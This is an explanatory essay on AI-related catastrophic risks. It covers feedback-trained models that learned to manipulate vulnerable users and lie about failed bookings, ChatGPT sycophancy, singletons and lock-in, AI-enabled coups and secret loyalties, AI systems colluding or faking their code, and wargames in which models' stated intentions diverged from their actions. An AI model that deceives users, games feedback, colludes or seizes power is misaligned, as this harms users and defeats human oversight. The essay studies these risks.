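In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, users who were tempted by drugs or violence gave good ratings to a chatbot that encouraged them, and the model learned to do so within a few rounds of training. In another task, the model learned to tell users that a ticket booking had succeeded when it had failed.

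The researchers then made only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users exploitable in this way. The model learned to identify those users from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

Adding ordinary safety examples did little to fix the problem, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model began talking users out of booking instead.

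No real people took part, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, but this was too unstable to increase the harm. Their results are good evidence that a system can learn to exploit a measure of satisfaction, but they do not show that a system can reshape what people want over months or years.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial before the release had liked the new version, although some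 expert testers thought it felt slightly off. The flattery was obvious enough that people complained, and OpenAI could still restore the old model, but a model that flattered only 2 percent of its users would be harder to catch.

### What happens to heavy users

About one in five US adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by 2025, according to surveys cited in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026). It is much less clear whether this changes people for the worse.

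The largest trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, is reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to a type of conversation. People who spent more time using the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But the researchers did not assign how long people used it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to use it more.

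The randomized comparisons are less alarming. People assigned a chatbot with an emotionally engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day on average, against 5.6 minutes for those assigned a neutral voice. At equal usage, both voice groups were slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether chatbots made people lonelier overall.

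A smaller trial, described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did have such a group. Researchers assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in this trial the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that the word games were more habit-forming four weeks later.

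Averages like these could hide serious harm to a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If those users are also the easiest to exploit, a trial of ordinary volunteers would include few of the people most at risk.

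Suh and colleagues followed people for longer, surveying 114 adults a year after asking why they used AI. They measured problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. People with stronger motives of any kind, including practical ones, reported more of it. Using AI to manage feelings explained more of this link than frequency of use did. That result probably comes partly from how they measured problematic use, because they based their measure on a questionnaire that treats turning to a chatbot to relieve anxiety as a sign of a problem. They also measured problematic use only at the end, so they could not show that it had grown.

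The most serious claims are still allegations. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Even if courts accept every claim, the cases will establish that a chatbot harmed particular people, but not how common such harm is.

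### From some users to a whole civilization

The evidence is strongest for the first two steps of the pathway, that developers train on signs of satisfaction and that models learn to exploit them. The evidence for lasting changes in what people want consists of correlations and some worrying individual cases. The closest thing to evidence for the last step is that some people feel distress or loss when a company changes or removes their AI companion, but this is far from a whole population losing all wish to live differently. Even the heaviest user in the trial by Fang and colleagues averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

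The change would also have to reach almost everyone. Suppose that 99 percent of 8 billion people withdrew into AI-made pleasure and had so few children that each generation was half the size of the last. Suppose the other 1 percent abstained, grew by a fifth each generation and passed on their way of life. After six generations there would be about 240 million abstainers and 124 million others. Humanity would be much smaller, but it could recover. For the loss to be permanent, AI-made pleasure would have to keep drawing in the abstainers' children, or someone would have to prevent people from abstaining.

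## Permanent rule by a single power

A singleton can prevent any threat to its own rule, so that rule could be permanent. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) adds that a singleton must effectively control major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world government would not qualify if an independent space colony lay within reach of Earth.

The definition doesn't specify who rules or how well. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, an alliance that acted as one, or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. Even a moral code might count, if its followers favoured one another so strongly that everyone else had reason to join. A singleton can contain many people with conflicting goals, as a democracy does, and it might do little more than guarantee security.

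Lock-in is a state of the world, good or bad, that has become extremely hard to change for a very long time. Under a definition by the physicist Jess Riedel that appears in *What is lock-in?*, an AI singleton's values are locked in if they never change. A world republic that rewrote its laws after every election would be a singleton but would lock in very little.

### How one power could come to rule

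The simplest route is for one country or company to make a breakthrough in AI and use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, finds this highly implausible. In his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), he argues that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its discoverer could remake world politics.

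Whether a small lead in AI would be decisive depends partly on how fast AI improves. Suppose the leader's rivals are three months behind. If capability doubles once a year, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(3/12), or about 1.2. If it doubles every month, the lead is a factor of 2³ = 8. Even that might not be decisive, since a weaker rival with nuclear weapons could still deter an attack.

Another route is a coup. Would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that this check disappears once AI can do those jobs. A head of state could deploy military robots that obey the leader rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that governments and armies later adopt. A small group could also keep the most capable AI systems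 for itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade.

A coup captures only one country, so the plotters would become a singleton only if that country could then dominate the rest. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily use humans to keep it in check. A misaligned AI could then take power for itself, which would be the deliberate-targeting scenario.

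Countries might also create a singleton by agreement. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war, and thinks another catastrophe could build support for something stronger. Caplan says the countries of Western and Central Europe, after centuries of quarrelling, moved perhaps halfway to a regional government without conquest. He adds that other regions could copy them, and the resulting blocs could merge.

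Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to nation states and international organizations. That trend is a weak guide to the future. Three years later, Caplan saw a recent trend towards secession, and Bostrom grants that cryptography could make centralized control harder.

### What ended past dictatorships

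Caplan examines totalitarianism, in which a government tries to remake its people by controlling almost every part of their lives. The main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. Nazi rule ended after less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Communist Party lost power in 1991. Caplan concludes that these regimes could have lasted much longer.

Only defeat in war removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their power was very secure even while millions of people starved. Later, Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union broke up. Caplan thinks these later leaders could still have sustained totalitarian policies but were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth for them.

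Past totalitarian leaders lost faith in their systems largely because they could see richer and happier countries abroad. A regime can seal itself off, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its neighbours and may become weak enough for them to conquer. If it stays open, doubts reach its future leaders. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. With no foreigners to envy, copy or fear, it could stagnate without endangering its rule.

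### What AI would change

The technologies that worried Caplan in 2008 were mostly biological, such as brain scans, genetic screening and longer lives for leaders. The case for worrying about AI took longer to develop. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument for this century's importance, because no in-depth technical report supported it.

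*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue fixed goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. AGI means AI that can do essentially any mental work a human can.

Human movements forget or reinterpret what their founders wanted. A digital file can survive almost unchanged, because computers can compare several copies and correct any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks. With seven copies, the majority is wrong only if at least four flip together. The probability of that is about

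35 × (10⁻⁶)⁴ = 3.5 × 10⁻²³,

where 35 is the number of ways to choose four copies out of seven. For a file of a billion bits and a check every day for a million years, the expected number of wrong bits is about 0.00001. This takes care of the decaying atom in Turchin and Denkenberger's scenario, but not of a hacker or a design fault that alters every copy in the same way.

People can preserve the wording of a goal and still disagree about what it means, as judges do about constitutions whose text has not changed. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest also preserving the minds that interpret the goal. If the AI officials drifted, the institution could restart a copy of the original AI, have it review the officials' decisions, and replace those officials.

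Copying would also ease the succession problem that undid Stalin's and Mao's systems. AI officials don't grow old, and each replacement can be identical to its predecessor. Human guards may refuse to shoot at a crowd that includes their neighbours, but an AI enforcer that shared the ruler's goals would not refuse. All this assumes that developers can give an AI exactly the goals they choose, which they cannot yet do reliably. If they failed, the regime might lock in the AI's goals instead of its founders'.

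Bostrom lists surveillance among the technologies that could make a singleton permanently stable. Caplan doubts that it would prolong totalitarian rule by much. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet population afraid, and the main danger to the regime came from sceptics inside the party who hid their doubts until they reached the top. AI surveillance would therefore matter most if rulers used it on their own officials. Human spies are too few to follow everything officials write and say, and they need to be watched too.

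AI does less to remove outside rivals. It could help one power defeat the others, but Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution that can already resist any challenger. A power without that strength would still face several pressures that Bostrom says act on badly run states today: competitors overtake them, foreign armies intervene, people leave, and successful societies elsewhere inspire reform.

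### Caplan's 5 percent

Caplan gives a 5 percent probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He also gives figures for how new information would change his mind:

| What happens | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
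| No further information | 5% |
| The same screening, with reproductive freedom | 3% |
| The number of countries does not fall | 0.1% |

Almost all of the risk comes from political union. Let r be the probability that the number of countries falls to one. That case contributes 0.25r to the total, so

0.25r ≤ 0.05, which gives r ≤ 0.2.

If a totalitarian world government requires a united world, r must be close to 0.2. Caplan's estimate then combines a 20 percent chance that the world unites with a 25 percent chance that the union, once formed, becomes totalitarian and lasts. Someone who kept the 25 percent but thought unification more likely than not would get an estimate of more than 12 percent.

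Both numbers are guesses based on very few cases. Caplan counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically a single observation. His estimate also gives little weight to the chance that a country or company conquers the world with AI, because he had already dismissed that route. The estimate covers a thousand years, so the risk would be about 0.5 percent per century if spread evenly.

Caplan did not find his own figure alarming, and wrote in a 2008 post for Econlib that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, also rates such an outcome as not particularly likely. A regime trying to make its rule permanent would face serious technical obstacles and resistance from its citizens and the rest of the world.

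### Why such a regime might still fall

Permanent rule requires a very low annual risk of collapse. A regime with a 1 percent risk each year has about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, it would need an annual risk below about 1 in 1.4 million.

The risk need not stay constant, however. Suppose it is 20 percent in the first century and halves in each century after that. The probability that the regime never falls is then

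0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65.

The dispute is over whether the danger to a regime keeps shrinking as it improves its defences, or whether some danger always remains.

Drift in the rulers' AI systems is one reason to expect some danger to remain. Without further learning, the systems will eventually meet situations they handle badly, but if the rulers let them keep learning, they may change in ways that nobody notices. The rulers could use an original copy of a system to detect such changes, but only if the copy understood a world very different from the one it was trained in.

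Succession remains a problem wherever humans keep the final say. Unless medicine advances a great deal, even a dictator with perfectly loyal machines will die, and a successor will need control of those machines. If a group rules, its members may quarrel, and each would have an AI force. Settling space would make splits more likely, because a message takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star beyond the Sun. Identical AI governors might hold such an empire together, but only while their goals remained the same.

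An asteroid, a new disease or an encounter with an alien civilization could also bring a regime down. Totalitarian governments may be slow to see such shocks coming, because people are afraid to report bad news. Caplan gives the example of Stalin, who ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI advisers might still report bad news, but if a ruler trained them on approval, they might flatter instead, as the 2025 version of ChatGPT did.

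The fall of a singleton could also be harmful. If the AI systems that ran everything broke down, or a disaster destroyed the government, no outside society could help the survivors rebuild.

### Whether a singleton would be worth the risk

Some people would accept the danger of permanent rule because a singleton could prevent other disasters. Bostrom argues that a world of independent powers may be unable to stop arms races, a wasteful rush to colonize space, or evolutionary pressures that lead to terrible outcomes. A singleton could stop all of them. It could also prevent a group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else, if it formed before the group gained that lead.

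The legal scholar Ilya Somin takes the opposite view in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*. He supports free trade and migration, and objects to a world government partly because people could no longer escape bad policies by moving to another country. He also thinks that it could slide into totalitarianism, and that humanity can solve its problems without it. Bostrom accepts that a singleton makes all of civilization depend on a single power, but suggests that a good one might protect itself by keeping a variety of societies within it.

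Caplan puts the probability of lasting totalitarianism at 0.1 percent if the number of countries does not fall and 25 percent if it falls to one. Anyone who considers permanent totalitarianism as bad as extinction should therefore want a world government only if it reduces other existential risks by at least about 25 percentage points. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be even worse than extinction, in which case the reduction would have to be larger.

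More limited cooperation, such as a treaty with inspections, might provide much of the protection with less of the danger. But 80,000 Hours warns that institutions for monitoring and enforcement also centralize power, which a totalitarian group could then seize.

### Lock-in without a ruler

Beliefs and values could also become fixed without anyone imposing them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) studies a loop in which language models learn from what people write, influence what people think, and then learn from people again. Someone who mistakes the AI's answer for an independent opinion counts their own view twice, because the AI learned that view from people like them.

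In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At every step, each person makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement and tells the AI their current estimate and how confident they are in it. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's report a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's announcement a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own.

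Suppose that part of each person's confidence, an amount c, is only an echo of earlier reports. The AI adds up N − 1 reports and picks up (N−1)λ₁c. Each person then takes back (N−1)λ₁λ₂c. The echo grows with every round trip if

(N−1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The apparent evidence grows exponentially, whereas real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, so errors in the early measurements outweigh everything people learn later. For 100 people and one AI, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this. In simulations, groups converged on the true value when the product of the number of people and the two weights was 0.9, but all 15 groups settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

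The theorem proves that such a group will miss the true value, but the error may be small. The theorem also assumes that people never realize the AI is repeating their own views. Qiu and colleagues mention that fact-checking could help correct people's beliefs. They also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold.

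The researchers also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, opinions on questions from a Reddit debating forum. In each round, another copy summarized everyone's opinions, and the 100 copies consulted it as an expert before updating their own. The researchers scored each opinion from 0 to 1, and the group converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. On one topic, the legacy of the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average had started close to 0.5.

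Averaging the opinions would have produced agreement near the middle in that case, so the move to an extreme probably comes from how these models summarize and respond to opinions. The simulated people also followed instructions about how much to trust the expert and received no new evidence that might have changed their minds, so real people may behave quite differently.

The researchers looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5.

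If the loop exists, variety should fall faster after the website switches to a model trained on newer human data. On the researchers' main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test, although the result for one switch was less clear on other measures. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

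Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain what caused the drops. Messages might also have become less varied because people changed what they use chatbots for, rather than what they believe. The data are a reason to run a proper experiment, but they are far from showing that beliefs have become permanent.

### When stability becomes a catastrophe

*The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes an existential catastrophe as getting locked into a bad set of futures. One form is an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization survives but has little or no value. To fit this description, the futures must be both locked in and bad. A cruel world government that fell after a century might kill millions of people without being an existential catastrophe. Lock-in can also be welcome. Few people would object to a world in which slavery could never return, and a permanent but decent world government might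 not be a catastrophe.

Ord distinguishes dystopias by who wants them. A few people may impose one on everyone else, as in Caplan's totalitarian state. Nobody may want it, but competition keeps anyone from leaving. Or most people may want it, for example because they share a false belief or have grown used to empty pleasures, so popular support doesn't prove that a locked-in world is good.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill discusses a wider range of events that could steer the future for an extremely long time, even if they do not fix every detail. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists AGI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, space settlement, the first immortal beings, the design of new kinds of beings, and people's ability to alter themselves in lasting ways. He is not confident that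 these will happen, but thinks they are fairly likely to become possible within our lifetimes.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If V is the value of the future and H is what happens this century, then

Var(V) = Var(E[V | H]) + E[Var(V | H)].

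The first term is the uncertainty that this century's events resolve, and the second is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. MacAskill's estimate makes the first term about a third of the total. This does not mean the chance of catastrophe is one in three, because the variance would also fall if people secured a good future.

A singleton that kept life comfortable and peaceful but permanently ruled out a far better future is harder to classify. It would not be a dystopia in Ord's sense, because life in it would have considerable value. It could still be an existential catastrophe, depending on how much more humanity could otherwise have achieved.

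## War between AI systems

If no singleton forms, the world may become multipolar, with several powerful AI systems or AI-equipped actors, none of them dominant. They could go to war with each other. The winner might then become a lasting singleton, but many people could die first, including people neither side wanted to harm.

### Three kinds of AI war

AI systems might fight one another over goals of their own. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, describe two ways this would kill people. First, the computers that run an AI are in places where people live, so attacking the computers would also harm the people nearby. An AI would probably hide and spread itself over many sites, which would make precise attacks impossible. Second, the effects could reach countries that had no part in the conflict, for example if a cyberweapon spread out of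 control.

States might also fight after handing military decisions to AI, intending to kill their enemies but not to destroy humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that the two sides' orders could together cover everyone, if one side's AI is told to kill everyone outside a group and the other side's AI is told to kill everyone inside it. Real war aims are rarely so extreme, and the greater danger may come from side effects such as nuclear winter, which would cause famine far from the fighting.

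Finally, people might make every decision themselves and still go to war because of AI, a risk that at least one survey of experts counts separately. A state falling behind in AI might bomb a rival's data centres and chip factories while it still could, or it might mistake an accident for an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from experts in both countries that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other government was responsible. If it guessed wrong, the victims would again include people in neutral countries.

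Only an extraordinarily destructive war would be an existential catastrophe. Vermeer's team at RAND thought that some people would survive even if every nuclear warhead exploded. Turchin and Denkenberger think that two AIs with huge arsenals built up against each other could fight a much worse war, but they don't estimate how likely such a war is.

### Why two rational sides would fight

War destroys things that both sides want, so both could gain by agreeing to the same outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon set out to explain why they often fail to do so. His model applies to any two parties that can weigh gains and losses, including AI systems.

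Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, such as all the computing power in a region. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability 0.6, and the war costs each side 15. On average, fighting gives A

0.6 × 100 − 15 = 45

and gives B

0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25.

Any split that gives A between 45 and 75 is therefore better for both sides than war. The range is 30 wide, which equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting. As long as fighting causes some loss and both sides agree on the odds, some peaceful split is better for both.

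However, the two sides may disagree about the odds. Suppose A has secretly found a flaw in B's defences and believes it will win with probability 0.95. A now expects 80 from a war and demands at least that much. B still thinks A's chance is 0.6 and will concede at most 75, so no split satisfies both. A could prove its strength by revealing the flaw, but then B would repair it. If A only claims to be strong, B has no reason to believe it, because a weak opponent would make the same claim.

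With these costs, bargaining fails once the two sides' estimates of A's chances differ by more than 0.3 in this direction. AI could greatly lower that limit by reducing the costs of war. If drones and cyberattacks cut the cost to 3 for each side, a difference of more than 0.06 would be enough for bargaining to fail.

The two sides may also agree on the odds but expect them to change. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today but will fall to 0.2 when B finishes a better AI system. B will then concede at most 20 + 15 = 35. A can get 45 by fighting now, so it does. B would promise A a permanent share of 50, but nothing would make B keep that promise once it was stronger.

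| Situation | Least that A accepts | Most that B concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Both put A's chance at 0.6 | 45 | 75 |
| A puts its own chance at 0.95 | 80 | 75 |
| A's chance will soon fall to 0.2 | 45, by fighting now | 35, once B is stronger |

A slow change in power is less dangerous than a sudden one, because B can pay A in advance. Suppose B lets A have the entire prize until the new system is ready, and that this period accounts for a share s of the prize's total value. A receives 100s during the period. Afterwards B will concede at most 20(1−s) + 15, so A's total is at most

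100s + 20(1−s) + 15 = 80s + 35.

This reaches 45 when s is one eighth. If a prize yields the same benefit every year and a side discounts the future by 5 percent a year, that side needs almost three years to collect one eighth of the prize's value. A state with that much warning could secure peace this way, but a breakthrough that shifted the balance within weeks would leave no time.

If a war would kill a billion people whom neither A nor B cares about, each side still loses only 15 by fighting, and every number in the table stays the same. Even a little concern for those people could make a settlement possible. When A puts its chance of winning at 0.95, it demands at least 80 and B offers at most 75. If each side also counted the deaths as a loss of 3, A would accept 77 and B would offer up to 78, so they could settle.

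If only one of two rival AI systems cares about people, it has more to lose from war, so the other can demand more. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an AI indifferent to people could blackmail a friendly one by threatening to release a deadly virus. People would be hostages, and killing them would be deliberate, although the purpose would be to defeat the other AI.

### The case for expecting AI war

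A war between AI systems requires at least two that are strong enough to fight. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expected the first self-improving AI to leave all others far behind, but Turchin and Denkenberger disagree. They estimate that about 100 teams are trying to build AGI, all within two years of one another. If the teams succeed at evenly spaced times, each will finish only about seven days after the one before, which may be too soon for the leader to have gained a decisive advantage. If an AI escaped, its owners might also run a second copy to hunt it down, creating a rival of equal strength.

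The figure of seven days is two years divided by 100. With five serious teams over the same two years, the gap would be almost five months. The first launch could shorten the gap, since other teams might rush to start their own systems before they were ready. The estimate depends heavily on how many teams are really close to success.

Turchin and Denkenberger then argue that rival AIs would arm themselves. An AI whose goals cover the whole Earth can't fully achieve them while a rival with different goals holds power, so it has a reason to build weapons. This applies to a benevolent AI too, because it would want to protect people from worse systems. An AI with no interest in fighting would have to adopt military goals temporarily or lose to a rival that did. Each AI's weapons would give the others another reason to arm.

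Two AIs that both aimed to help people might still be enemies if, for example, one cared only about humans and the other about all living things. Turchin and Denkenberger compare them to the Christian countries that fought one another during the Reformation.

A superintelligent AI might foresee where an arms race was leading and still fail to avoid it, because it would not control what its rivals did. Turchin and Denkenberger note that scientists predicted the nuclear arms race in the 1940s, and that their prediction did not prevent it.

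This is a good argument that AI systems would arm, but states can arm for decades without fighting. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposing aims and enormous arsenals but never fought a full-scale war against each other. In Fearon's account, war requires both incompatible goals and something that prevents a deal. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest two obstacles to a deal: an AI could lie about its goals, and a side that is losing its advantage has a reason to attack early. They also think a cold war could turn into open fighting by accident, which would not require bargaining to fail.

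### Whether AI systems could bind themselves to a deal

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to overcome the obstacles that keep human governments from settling their disputes. Turchin and Denkenberger associate this view with Andrew Critch, who wrote in 2017 about AIs that negotiate well and might merge into one.

An AI could let its rival read its source code, which no human leader can do. In a 2014 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues showed how this could produce trust. Two programs that must each choose whether to cooperate or attack could both follow the same rule: cooperate if there is a proof that the other will cooperate, and otherwise attack.

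The rule looks circular, because each program's choice depends on the other's. A result in logic called Löb's theorem resolves this. Under the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a certain statement is true whenever it has a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate.

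A and B could go further and merge. They would build a successor that devoted 60 percent of the prize to A's goals and 40 percent to B's, and then shut themselves down. Both would do better than the 45 and 25 they expected from war. B could not go back on the deal after becoming stronger, because B would no longer exist.

Turchin and Denkenberger object that source code can be faked. B might show A one program while running another, or keep a hidden copy of itself. They think that if even one AI could not prove its good faith, all of them would have to arm. Genuine code would not be enough to prove the good faith of current AI systems either, because they consist largely of billions of learned numbers, and even their developers can't reliably read a system's goals from those numbers. An AI that showed everything to a rival would also expose all its weaknesses.

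These doubts are serious, but verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that with probability q the merger is a trick and A ends up with nothing. A still prefers the merger to war if

(1−q) × 60 > 45,

which is true whenever q is below 25 percent. For B, the limit is 37.5 percent. If war cost each side only 3, however, A would accept no more than a 5 percent chance of a trick. AI systems are therefore most likely to merge when war would be ruinous for them, and least likely when one could disable the other cheaply in a surprise attack.

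*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) notes that agents able to make binding promises can also make credible threats, or lock themselves into a commitment that turns out to be a mistake. Turchin and Denkenberger give an extreme example, in which several AIs each build a weapon that will destroy the world unless their demands are met. If the demands conflict, they can't all be met, so no one can prevent a catastrophe.

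Hammond and his co-authors describe three ways in which groups of AI agents can fail: conflict; miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal get in one another's way; and collusion, in which agents cooperate when people would not want them to. Collusion is a reason to doubt that merging would keep people safe, because a deal between A and B divides the whole prize between them, and neither needs to leave a share for humans.

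### Military decisions delegated to AI

States might hand decisions to AI because they fear being slower than their enemies. Turchin and Denkenberger quote a character in Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation* who predicts that the superpowers will build ever-larger strategic computers. In this scenario, the computer requests money to improve itself, and the other side may take the lead if parliament stops to debate the request, so parliament eventually loses its power to decide.

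Delegation could also make threats of nuclear retaliation more convincing, because it removes the possibility that a leader will lose their nerve. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

Once both sides have delegated military decisions to AI, a war could start quickly. Turchin and Denkenberger compare it to the stock market crash of May 2010. Two military AIs might respond to each other in a stable way for a long time, then escalate from weak cyberattacks to strong ones within minutes or even milliseconds. US regulators found that a five-second pause in futures trading helped to end the crash. Nobody has the authority to impose a pause on two hostile armies the way an exchange can on its traders.

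Each part of a military AI could also fail on its own. A planning system might advise commanders that they must strike first or lose permanently. A control system could send a wrong order to every unit. An early-warning system could raise a false alarm, as older systems have. Turchin and Denkenberger think officers would find an AI's mistake harder to recognize. Petrov correctly dismissed the Soviet alarm in 1983, but that would have been harder if the system had also given him a persuasive explanation.

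### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested how five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, behaved when they controlled countries in a simulation. In each run, one model made the decisions for all eight fictional countries over 14 turns. Every model escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

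That experiment had no human players, but Payne also describes a 2024 experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models' behavior.

In a more detailed study, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources, fear of a first strike and a threat to a regime's survival.

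On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. They moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given descriptions of the actions but not the numbers Payne used to rank them. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident or an unauthorized act. Only that model was informed of the replacement.

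Every game included nuclear threats or displays by at least one side. The percentages below are for each model's games:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases, only one of which was a deliberate choice. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action and the simulation turned it into all-out war. One of those actions was a campaign that GPT-5.2 described as strictly limited to military targets. In a real war, that accident would have killed civilians the AI had meant to spare.

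The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none chose any of them during the study. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

Some of the games resemble the failures in Fearon's model. In one, Claude was well ahead on the eleventh of twelve turns, thought GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening, and expected at most a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 instead threatened a strategic strike and won. Claude had misjudged its opponent, and the approaching deadline left GPT-5.2 little time to avoid defeat.

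GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline, but in only 17 percent of its open-ended games. Against other models, it won six of its eight games with a deadline and none of its four open-ended games. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the study can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

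The models' announcements also did not reliably predict their behaviour. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time when the stakes were low, but it went further than it had announced 60 percent of the time at the highest levels of escalation. Promises between such systems would be of little use without some way to check that they were being kept.

We can't tell from the simulations how often a real crisis would turn nuclear. There were only twenty-one games, none with human players for comparison, and Payne chose how often accidents happened. He also gave the leaders personalities, at least one of them risk-tolerant and unpredictable, which may have encouraged escalation. The models had full command, whereas a government might use one only as an adviser. The strongest result is probably the complete absence of concessions, because it held for all three models in every scenario.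 But a model might refuse to concede simply because it treated the crisis as a game to win.

### What the United States and China have agreed

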